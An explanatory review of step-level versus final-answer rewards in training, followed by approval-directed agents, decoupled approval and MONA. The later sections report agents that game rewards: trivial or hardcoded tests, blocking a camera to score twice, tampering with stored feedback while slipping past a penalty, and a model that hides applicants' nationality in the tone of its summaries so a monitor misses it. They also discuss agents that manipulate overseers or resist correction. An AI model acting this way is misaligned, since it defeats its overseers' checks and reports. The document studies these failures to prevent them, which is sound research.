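In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school math problems. They trained one version of a language model to imitate full solutions written by people. Another version wrote 96 solutions to each problem and learned from those that reached the right answer. In the test, each version wrote 96 solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer.

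| What the model learned from | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a mistake in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| full solutions | 22.3 per cent | 11.4 per cent |
| final answers | 23.5 per cent | 19.8 per cent |

The final answers were one to four tokens long, while the full solutions ran to hundreds. The reasoning figures are uncertain because the people checking the solutions often disagreed. Counting only the mistakes both checkers marked gives 4.8 and 7.9 per cent, and counting those either marked gives 18.0 and 31.7 per cent. In one solution, a model reached the right answer by reasoning that "there are 2 days in a day".

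Uesato and colleagues also trained two kinds of reward model to choose among solutions. For one, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which produced 9,856 labels for whether the working was correct so far. The other was trained only on whether each solution ended in the right answer, and learned to predict this after every step. These predictions were Q-values, so the model evaluated actions even though its training data concerned only outcomes.

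The two reward models were about equally good at choosing solutions, with final-answer errors of 14.1 per cent for the one trained on step labels and 14.8 per cent for the one trained on final answers. The predictions of the model trained on final answers matched people's step labels 85 per cent of the time, but the final-answer labels only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps can lead to good scores.

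*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used harder problems and far more labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions. Labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative, and for most of the data stopped at the first negative step. These labels mainly measured correctness, although a positive step also had to make progress towards the solution. The resulting reward model scored a solution by the probability that every step was correct. When it chose among many solutions to each of 500 test problems, it picked a correct one 78.2 per cent of the time. On recent science and mathematics exams it scored 72.9 per cent, against 63.8 per cent for a reward model trained on final answers.

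Those two reward models had learned from different solutions, so for a fairer comparison the researchers had the large reward model, instead of human labellers, label the same solutions in both ways. Smaller reward models trained on the step labels chose better at every data set size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final answers because they had too few step labels.

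Developers have since come to rely mainly on rewards for final answers. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) observe in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* that most reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers rewards only the final answer. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), these rewards are easy to collect when a program can check the result, while step rewards are harder to collect and easier for a model to exploit if they are badly specified.

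Developers who do use step labels often generate them automatically, and *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) surveys ways to do this with less computation. A common method is to have a model finish a solution many times from a given step and count how often it succeeds. The success rate estimates the step's Q-value, so these labels measure how good an action is, whereas the human labels mainly recorded whether a step was correct.

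### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that a learner can often do without step rewards, because it can work out suitable ones from total scores. Their procedure starts with a fixed collection of trajectories, each with only a total:

1. Split the trajectories into two halves.
2. Using the first half, find the step rewards whose sums come closest to the totals, as measured by squared error.
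3. Use these rewards to label every step in the second half.
4. Give the labelled trajectories to any learning method that needs step rewards.

Suppose the cleaning robot chooses at random between sweeping and mopping on each shift, and its owner gives one score at the end of the day. The score is 5 for sweeping twice, 6 for sweeping then mopping, and 8 for mopping then sweeping. We can fit these scores with morning rewards of 3 for sweeping and 6 for mopping, and evening rewards of 2 for sweeping and 3 for mopping. These rewards predict a score of 9 for mopping twice, even if the robot has never done that.

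Morning rewards of 0 and 3 with evening rewards of 5 and 6 fit equally well, and also predict 9. Compared with the first set, they are 3 lower for both morning jobs and 3 higher for both evening jobs, so the differences cancel whatever the robot does. If a set of rewards were wrong by different amounts for the two morning jobs, some of the totals would be wrong, because the robot's evening choice doesn't depend on its morning job, and the same evening rewards couldn't offset both errors. The proof extends this argument to every state that appears often in the data.

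The data must also cover the states and actions that matter. Let *C* be the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, between how often a new policy reaches a state and takes an action there and how often the data do. With *n* trajectories of *H* steps, totals between 0 and 1, and *N* candidate reward functions, the error in the policy's estimated value is, with probability 1 − δ, at most a constant times

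*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* ln(*N*/δ)/*n*)

If *C* and *N* stay the same, doubling the number of steps therefore requires eight times as many trajectories for the same guarantee.

Covering single steps is much easier than covering whole trajectories. If the robot tosses a coin to choose its job on each of 20 shifts, each job appears on each shift in about half the records, so *C* is at most 2. But any particular sequence of 20 jobs appears only about once in a million records.

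Jia and colleagues conclude that if step labels work better in practice, the cause is probably the learning methods rather than a lack of information in the totals. Their conclusion depends on two conditions. First, the total must be a sum of rewards that each depend only on the current state and action, which rules out an owner who wants one sweep and one mop each day. Second, different histories must lead to the same states. When a language model chooses one token at a time, its state is all the text so far, so covering the last state means covering the whole trajectory. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they extend their result to direct preference optimization. Their guarantee is therefore much weaker for the systems in which developers most often use step labels.

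### Advantages as step rewards

Developers who estimate step labels by finishing solutions many times can use either Q-values or advantages as rewards. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages under any policy, even a bad one, lead to the same best policy as the true rewards. When we add up the advantages along a trajectory, the values of the states in between cancel on average, as the potentials did for Nora and Omar. The expected total for a policy π is therefore

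(expected return of π) − (expected return of the policy used to calculate the advantages)

The second term is the same for every π, so the ranking of policies does not change.

Using Q-values as step rewards can change which policy is best. Jia and colleagues prove this with a two-step example. In our version, a student chooses a short or a long method, then works carefully or carelessly. The short method earns 1 point with careful work and 0 without. The long method earns 2/3 with careful work and 1/2 without. We calculate the Q-values and advantages for a careless student who always chooses the short method.

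| Step | True reward | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| choose the short method | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| work carefully on it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1** | **1** | **1** |
| choose the long method | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| work carefully on it | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| **Total** | **2/3** | **7/6** | **2/3** |

A learner rewarded with the Q-values would choose the long method and lose 1/3 of a point. The 1/2 point that even careless work would earn is counted twice, once in the Q-value for choosing the long method and again in the Q-value for carrying it out. The advantages avoid this by subtracting what the student could already expect.

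The learner still has to plan ahead. At the first step, the long method has the higher advantage because the careless student would waste the short one. A learner that took the action with the highest advantage at each step would therefore wrongly choose the long method, but maximising the total advantage would avoid this mistake. If the advantages are calculated under the best policy, either approach works.

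Estimated advantages also work if their errors are small on the states and actions that policies visit, though the possible loss grows with the number of steps. Even an exact reward of this kind may not improve learning. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) trained a model with a potential-based step reward that left the best policies unchanged. The model behaved much like one trained only on final results with the same training budget.

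### When totals hide what the steps would reveal

Jia and colleagues assume a fixed dataset, while *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that choose each new attempt after seeing the results of earlier ones. If a moderate amount of data could cover the states and actions, the number of attempts such a learner needs grows only polynomially with the number of steps. Without this condition, learning from final results can take exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards, even in a task with two steps.

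In their example, the learner has to find a hidden direction in a space of *d* dimensions by guessing from a long list. Every wrong direction on the list has a similarity of at most 2/3 to the right one. As the guess gets more similar to the right direction, the reward for the first step rises and the reward for the second step falls, apart from a small bonus for guessing the right direction.

| Similarity of the guess | Average first reward | Average second reward | Average total |
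|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the right direction) | 7/9 | 0 | 7/9 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| −0.5 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

With step rewards, the learner can tell how close each guess is, and the number of attempts it needs grows roughly as *d*². The total shows only whether the guess was right, so a learner that sees only totals needs a number of attempts proportional to the length of the list. With 100 dimensions, the list can contain about 640 million directions.

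Fitting step rewards first can also fail when the learner chooses its own data. Suppose the first step always yields 0.20, and the second yields 0.20 for action A and 0.19 for action B. A learner that has tried only B has seen totals of 0.39. It could fit these totals by estimating 0 for the first step and, for the second, 0.38 for A and 0.39 for B. It would then keep choosing B and never discover that A is better. Chen and colleagues solve this by fitting rewards and values together and favouring estimates that allow a high return.

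Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, return to fixed data and study how many more trajectories are needed when only total rewards are recorded. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, their method comes within ε of the best policy with about *H*⁴*C*/ε² trajectories, where *C* here measures only how well the data cover the best policy. They also prove that no method can improve on the factor of *H*⁴. With step rewards, the corresponding lower limit is *H*³/ε². Ignoring constants, learning from totals therefore takes *H* times as many trajectories, or 10 times as many in a 10-step task. This extra factor appears even when each step has one state, two actions and no chance events, so it comes entirely from combining *H* rewards into one number.

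The cost is much higher when a task succeeds only if every step succeeds. We can picture a lock with a row of switches, each with one right setting, and a record of random attempts that shows only whether the lock opened. A failed attempt rules out a single combination. Ren and Xie prove that with *n* recorded attempts at a task of this kind, any learner's average shortfall is, in the worst case, at least

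¼ × (1 − *n* × 2^(1−*H*))

This is below 1/8 only when *n* is greater than 2^(*H*−2).

| Steps | Possible combinations | Attempts needed for a shortfall below 1/8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | more than 256 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | more than 262,144 |

If the record showed which switches were right, one attempt would reveal the whole combination. If it showed only how many were right, 21 attempts would be enough for 20 switches, since we could flip each switch in turn and see whether the number rose or fell. Each setting appears in about half the attempts, so the data cover the switches well. The difficulty arises because the final result multiplies the steps' successes instead of adding them.

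A competent solver succeeds more often than someone guessing a lock's combination. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, calculates that a process with 99 per cent accuracy at each of 100 steps gets all of them right in about 37 per cent of attempts. Final results are much more informative in this case than in the lock example, but they can still provide less information about early steps as more steps follow, because later steps make a good start harder to distinguish from a bad one.

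In Emadi's example, a factory with 50 stages tests 10,000 finished wafers. If the initial signal has a strength of 0.2 and each stage keeps 85 per cent of it, the test can assess a stage *k* steps from the end only while 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.85^*k* is at least about 1. The limit is about 47 stages, so the factory needs at least one earlier inspection. If each stage keeps 90 per cent, the limit is 72 stages and the final test is enough. If every stage weakens the signal equally, the best schedule spaces the inspections evenly.

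The step labels in Emadi's theory mark whether each step is correct, and adding them up can favor a solver that produces fewer valid proofs. A solver that makes exactly one mistake in every 100-step proof averages 99 correct steps but never produces a valid proof. Another that makes no mistakes half the time and ten mistakes otherwise averages 95, but half of its proofs are valid. Lightman and colleagues avoided this problem by multiplying the probabilities that the steps were correct. Adding advantages also avoids it, because each advantage measures how much a step changes the chance that the whole proof will succeed.

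### Comparing the two at the same cost

For a developer with a fixed budget, the best comparison would be between step labels and final-result labels that cost the same in total. When people do all the checking, the two kinds of label may cost about the same. Lightman and colleagues point out that without an answer to check against, people have to look for a solution's first mistake anyway to decide whether it is right. But if a program can check the answer, final-result labels cost very little.

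Palandye and colleagues trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on the same kind of grade-school problems that Uesato and colleagues used. They labelled a step correct if it matched a calculation in the reference solution, and mixed the reward for correct steps with a reward for the final answer in different proportions. They checked the validity of the reasoning on only 45 questions.

| Weight on step rewards | Right answers | Share of solutions with valid reasoning |
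|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.75 per cent | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 49.30 per cent | not reported |
| 0.5 | 57.40 per cent | not reported |
| 0.9 | 61.10 per cent | 0.60 |
| 1 | 63.73 per cent | 0.22 |

Step rewards alone gave the most right answers but the least valid reasoning, although the paper's abstract describes that reasoning as more valid. The model could earn step rewards for calculations that matched the reference solution even if its own solution made no sense as a whole, and it often wrote far more steps than the reference contained. Every version had the same number of training steps and attempts per problem, but step rewards required labelling every problem with a worked solution, while final-answer rewards required only a number.

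Two other experiments from 2026 also hold training constant or measure it, but don't equalise the cost of labels. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found that training on final answers alone made a model worse at abductive reasoning (inferring causes from observations). Giving step rewards a weight of 0.2 prevented this. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added scores from a step-judging model to final-answer training, and matched the usual method with about half as many attempts per problem. That saving doesn't fully account for the computation needed to run the judging model.

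*When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?* (2026) does account for the price of labels, but in a calculation rather than an experiment, and for a simpler prediction problem. A coarse label combines several fine ones with weights that the learner doesn't know. The calculation multiplies the price of each kind of label by the variance of its noise. When this product is 20 times as large for fine labels as for coarse ones, buying some coarse labels improves the result by only 0.15 per cent on average. The improvement is 5.39 per cent at 100 times and 7.97 per cent at 200 times. In this model, coarse labels can therefore be much cheaper than fine ones and still add little.

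The time it takes to label steps also depends on what people have to decide. In *ARM* (2026), a robotics study, five people labelled advantages directly by giving each sample a grade of +1, 0 or −1. They labelled 250 samples in an eight-hour shift, compared with 100 when they had to mark exactly where each part of the task began and ended.

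## Agents trained on an overseer's approval of each action

Developers who rate each step of a task usually still train the system to maximise the total rating over the whole task. Christiano's proposal in *Approval directed agents*, which prompted the 2014 exchange about utility functions for actions, uses each action's rating on its own. The agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action if the overseer thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. An agent with a goal would instead take the action it expected to lead to the best outcome.

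If Arthur plays chess, it makes the moves Hugh would think are good, even if it could find better ones. Christiano accepts that an action has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker judge limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. But Hugh doesn't have to rate most actions, because Arthur predicts the ratings. Arthur can make a choice in a second by predicting how Hugh would rate it after hours of thought, with help from assistants and computers. Hugh could also rate smaller decisions, such as which lines of play to examine, and together these could produce better chess than Hugh plays.

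### What the overseer needs to know

Judging outcomes directly might require evaluating whole futures, which could last billions of years and contain societies unlike any we know. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano argues that to judge an action well enough, an overseer needs to know only what the agent knows. Suppose an agent must choose between two boxes, and its evidence gives a 0.7 chance that a diamond is in the first. An overseer with the same evidence will approve of the first box. An agent whose goal was to get the diamond would also choose the first box with this evidence, even though a longer investigation might show that the diamond is in the second.

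An overseer who knows more than the agent has to choose the ratings carefully. In another of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and thinks Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying has one of 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Hugh could prevent this by giving −1,000 to driving onto a bridge that collapses. Crossing would then have an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9.01. Hugh could also give a low rating to crossing any bridge that Arthur doesn't know to be safe.

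The bridge is an exception to Christiano's point that only the order of an agent's utilities for actions affects its choices. Arthur doesn't control how Hugh will rate its actions. When Arthur is unsure of the ratings, each action is a gamble over possible ratings, so the sizes of the gaps between ratings also affect its choice.

### Errors in ratings and errors in goals

Christiano also expects errors in ratings to do less harm than errors in goals. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will act carelessly too, and Hugh will probably notice. But if a developer gives a capable agent a slightly wrong goal, the agent has a reason to hide the mistake and resist correction, because correction would make the goal harder to achieve. An approval-directed agent will shut down if the overseer rates shutting down highest, even if it believes it could serve people better by staying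 on.

The developer also doesn't have to decide in advance how the agent should reason about cases like Newcomb's problem, because the overseer can judge each case. But Oesterheld's analysis suggests that the agent's own decision theory can still affect what it does.

The argument is weaker for errors that an agent can search for. Suppose all available actions are equally good, and the overseer's rating of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest rating is too high by an average of 0.06 if there are two actions and 0.32 if there are 1,000, so a wider search finds larger errors.

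Christiano acknowledges that an agent, Arthur, that maximises the approval of its overseer, Hugh, might find actions that Hugh rates highly only because he doesn't understand them. Christiano suggests that Arthur should also make its internal decisions according to what Hugh would approve of. Hugh would not approve of a search for actions that confuse him, so Arthur would not carry one out. Christiano says the most important open question is probably whether anyone could build an intelligent agent this way without giving it internal goals.

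### Agents that influence their overseer

An agent might also change the ratings themselves. Suppose action X would raise all of the overseer's ratings by 0.2, perhaps by putting the overseer in a good mood, but the overseer always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. Christiano used these differences to illustrate the proposal, and we can fill in some ratings:

| | Rating of X | Rating of Y |
|---|---|---|
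| If the agent does Y | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| If the agent does X | 0.7 | 0.8 |

An agent that maximises the rating it will receive compares 0.7 for doing X with 0.6 for doing Y, and does X. An approval-directed agent compares the ratings that the overseer would give to X and Y in the same mood. If *q* is the chance that the agent will do X, the expected ratings are 0.5 + 0.2*q* for X and 0.6 + 0.2*q* for Y, so the agent does Y whatever *q* is. This works only if the overseer is willing to rate actions that the agent doesn't take.

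The protection can fail if the agent's influence changes the order of the ratings. Suppose an overseer rates being left alone 0.8 and being manipulated 0.2, but after being manipulated would rate them 0.4 and 1. If the agent thinks it will manipulate the overseer with probability *q*, the expected ratings are 0.8 − 0.4*q* for leaving the overseer alone and 0.2 + 0.8*q* for manipulation. Manipulation has the higher expected rating if *q* is above a half, so the agent's expectation that it will manipulate the overseer can be self-fulfilling. Christiano accepted that this could happen in principle, and suggested asking how the overseer would rate the action if the agent did not take it.

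### Whether goals are easier to learn

In *learn policies or goals*, Christiano lists several objections from other researchers. One is that a goal and a model of the world are often the simplest way to describe a policy. Another is that data about what people want is plentiful, whereas ratings of an agent's decisions are expensive. A third is that a learned goal may transfer better, as with the learner that knew Nora's rewards and walked when the buses stopped running.

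Christiano replies that inferring goals is one way to earn approval. If you were trying to please an alien overseer, you could watch how the aliens behave, infer what they value and help them get it. You would need only enough ratings to confirm that the overseer approves of actions that lead to what the aliens seem to want. Similarly, an agent that had inferred that Nora dislikes delays could predict that she would approve of walking if there were no buses.

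The agent can also treat an inferred goal as an approximation. Omar's choices under the old bus timetable fit many rewards, which can lead to different journeys under the new one. An agent that adopted one of these rewards as its goal might choose the wrong journey, but an approval-directed agent could ask Omar to rate the options under the new timetable.

This reply assumes that the learner can discover the strategy or that developers build it in. Swamy and colleagues' experiments on summaries suggest that a system that simply adjusts its actions to ratings may need many more ratings than one that infers a goal first.

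### Whether the difficulty has only moved

A commenter on the original post objected that Arthur still has to learn what people value, because people don't approve of actions in themselves. For example, whether Arthur should move its foot depends on where Arthur is going and why. Christiano replied that the point was to move this problem into the agent's predictions of what a person would approve of.

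*Abstract approval-direction* considers a broader version of the objection, that the proposal merely hides the problems. Someone still has to define whose approval counts and what it means for that person to think carefully, and has to build a system that reliably finds actions with high approval. Christiano agrees that these problems remain, but argues that they are just as serious for an agent with a goal.

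Training an agent on approval moves some of the forecasting from the agent to the overseer. To specify the traveller's rewards, we only have to say how bad each ten minutes of delay is, and the agent can work out the best route. But to rate going to the bus stop, an overseer has to estimate that action's Q-value, which depends on how long the bus will take and what the traveller will do at the stop. The advantage of approval is that the agent gains nothing from a plan whose steps the overseer wouldn't endorse.

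### Separating the rated action from the action taken

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) builds on Christiano's proposal with a training method called decoupled approval. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It performs one and asks the overseer to rate the other. Training then makes the rated action more or less likely, depending on the rating.

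Suppose an agent choosing between the earlier actions X and Y picks each equally often. Performing X raises the next rating by 0.2, whichever action the overseer is rating. The average rating therefore rises by 0.1 for both actions, from 0.5 to 0.6 for X and from 0.6 to 0.7 for Y, and training favours Y. If the overseer always rated the action performed, X would get 0.7 and Y would get 0.6. Uesato and colleagues prove that tampering does not change the average training update if it adds the same amount to the rating of every action.

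The researchers tested the method in a three-dimensional game in which an agent collects apples. The game stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. An episode counted as tampering if the stored feedback differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point.

| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
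| Ordinary rewards | 78 per cent | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84 per cent | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action performed | 18 per cent | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action | 6 per cent | 13.7 |
| Rewards stored where the agent couldn't reach them | 6 per cent | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval at all. An agent trained on approval of the action it performed tampered with the blocks when it came across them, but didn't seek them out. The penalty failed because the agent trained with it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, often without being detected.

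These results are averages of two runs. The approval came from a program that had already learned the game with rewards it couldn't tamper with. The experiment therefore shows what happens when an agent can interfere with a competent overseer's ratings, but not when the overseer misjudges the actions.

### Training on one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) used approval to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system takes several steps to earn a high reward by doing something its designers don't want. In their method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), at each step the agent maximises the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer rates the action that the agent actually takes, and training doesn't use later rewards to reinforce earlier actions.

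The overseer's estimates already account for later consequences, so adding them up over the whole task could repeat the mistake of treating values as rewards. In a blog post on the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that single actions are easier to judge than long plans, because a plan's early steps can lead to situations unlike any that people have experienced.

The paper proves that if the estimates are the values of an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. Suppose our traveller's overseer would always walk, which is worth −4 from either the office or the bus stop. At the stop, waiting is worth −1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −3 by the overseer's estimates, so the agent waits and does better than the overseer would. From the office, going to the stop is worth −1 − 4 = −5, so the agent walks home instead. It misses the best plan, going to the stop and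 waiting, which is worth −3, because that plan changes two steps of the overseer's policy and each estimate allows for changing only one.

Two of the experiments used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both methods used the same rewards, but ordinary training also used the second step's reward to reinforce the first step.

In the first experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model judged whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write trivial tests. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and a program that returned the list unchanged. With MONA, the model earned less of the measured reward, but its programs did better on separate tests.

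In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject the application. The researchers created data in which nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

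With MONA, the model scored about 0.4. With ordinary training it scored higher, but did much worse when the researchers changed only the applicants' nationalities. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively if the applicant was English, and a second model that checked the summaries for references to nationality didn't catch this. The model did the same in a run that accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality, so the check didn't cause the concealment.

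### When the overseer looks at results

In the loan experiment, the hacking returned when the ratings took into account what each summary led to, even though we might expect this information to improve an overseer's ratings. Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary, and used the result to rate the summary. The fixed model's decisions depended on the tone of the summaries, so the model in training learned to use that tone to convey nationality.

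Christiano had listed hindsight among the things that could help an overseer. Farquhar and colleagues instead require approval to depend on how good an action seems in advance. They consider it safest for overseers to predict how they would complete the task themselves, though this also restricts the agent most. If the overseer rates actions by their real outcomes, their method, MONA, becomes ordinary training. The overseer therefore has to rate actions without the best evidence about their consequences, to keep the agent from exploiting that evidence.

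### An overseer that has to learn

The third experiment used a small grid on which an agent was meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box, then push both into the hole and score twice. The approval came from a program that had the intended behaviour built in.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced this program with simple models that learned from examples to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to the hack. The table's first two rows come from data the original researchers released, and the third comes from Heath's best run with a learned overseer.

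| Training method | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5 per cent | 7.7 per cent |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| MONA with a learned overseer | 0 per cent | 11.9 per cent |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely pushes one box into the hole is unlikely to complete the longer hack. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. More training might have produced a competent agent or one that hacked.

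Farquhar and colleagues tested imperfect approval by adding random noise to the perfect overseer's estimates. With a lot of noise, the agent had to plan several steps ahead to do the task reliably, but the hack returned if it planned too far ahead. They still found a planning distance that gave good performance without hacking. Random noise is a milder test than a learned overseer, whose errors may all be in the same direction.

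Even a good human overseer would limit what the agent could learn. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts at first took for a blunder, and it won the game. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, because no overseer would have foreseen its value. In 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought those systems posed too little danger to justify the loss of performance.

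### Which errors remain

MONA removes the reward for setting up a hack several steps in advance, even one the overseer would never have noticed. But the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer in a single step. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that just listed the expected answer to each test. The experiment's designers could discourage this with a penalty for long programs because they could see the problem.

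A harmful plan can also succeed by accident if each of its steps looks good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim only that MONA removes the incentive for such plans. They add that an agent might still pursue them if it has acquired other goals.

The agent also inherits the overseer's mistakes about consequences. Suppose the buses have stopped running and the overseer doesn't know. An approval-directed agent will go to the bus stop even if it knows there are no buses, because it predicts that the overseer would approve. An agent with the correct rewards would walk home. But an agent whose rewards wrongly favoured being at the stop might wait there forever, while an overseer who saw an agent still waiting at midnight would tell it to walk.

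The approval-directed agent could solve its problem by telling the overseer about the buses before asking for a rating. Christiano suggests that agents could advise their overseers this way, and Farquhar and colleagues also allow an agent to explain why its action is a good idea. But they warn that these explanations can make single-step reward hacking more likely, since a persuasive explanation can win approval for a bad action.
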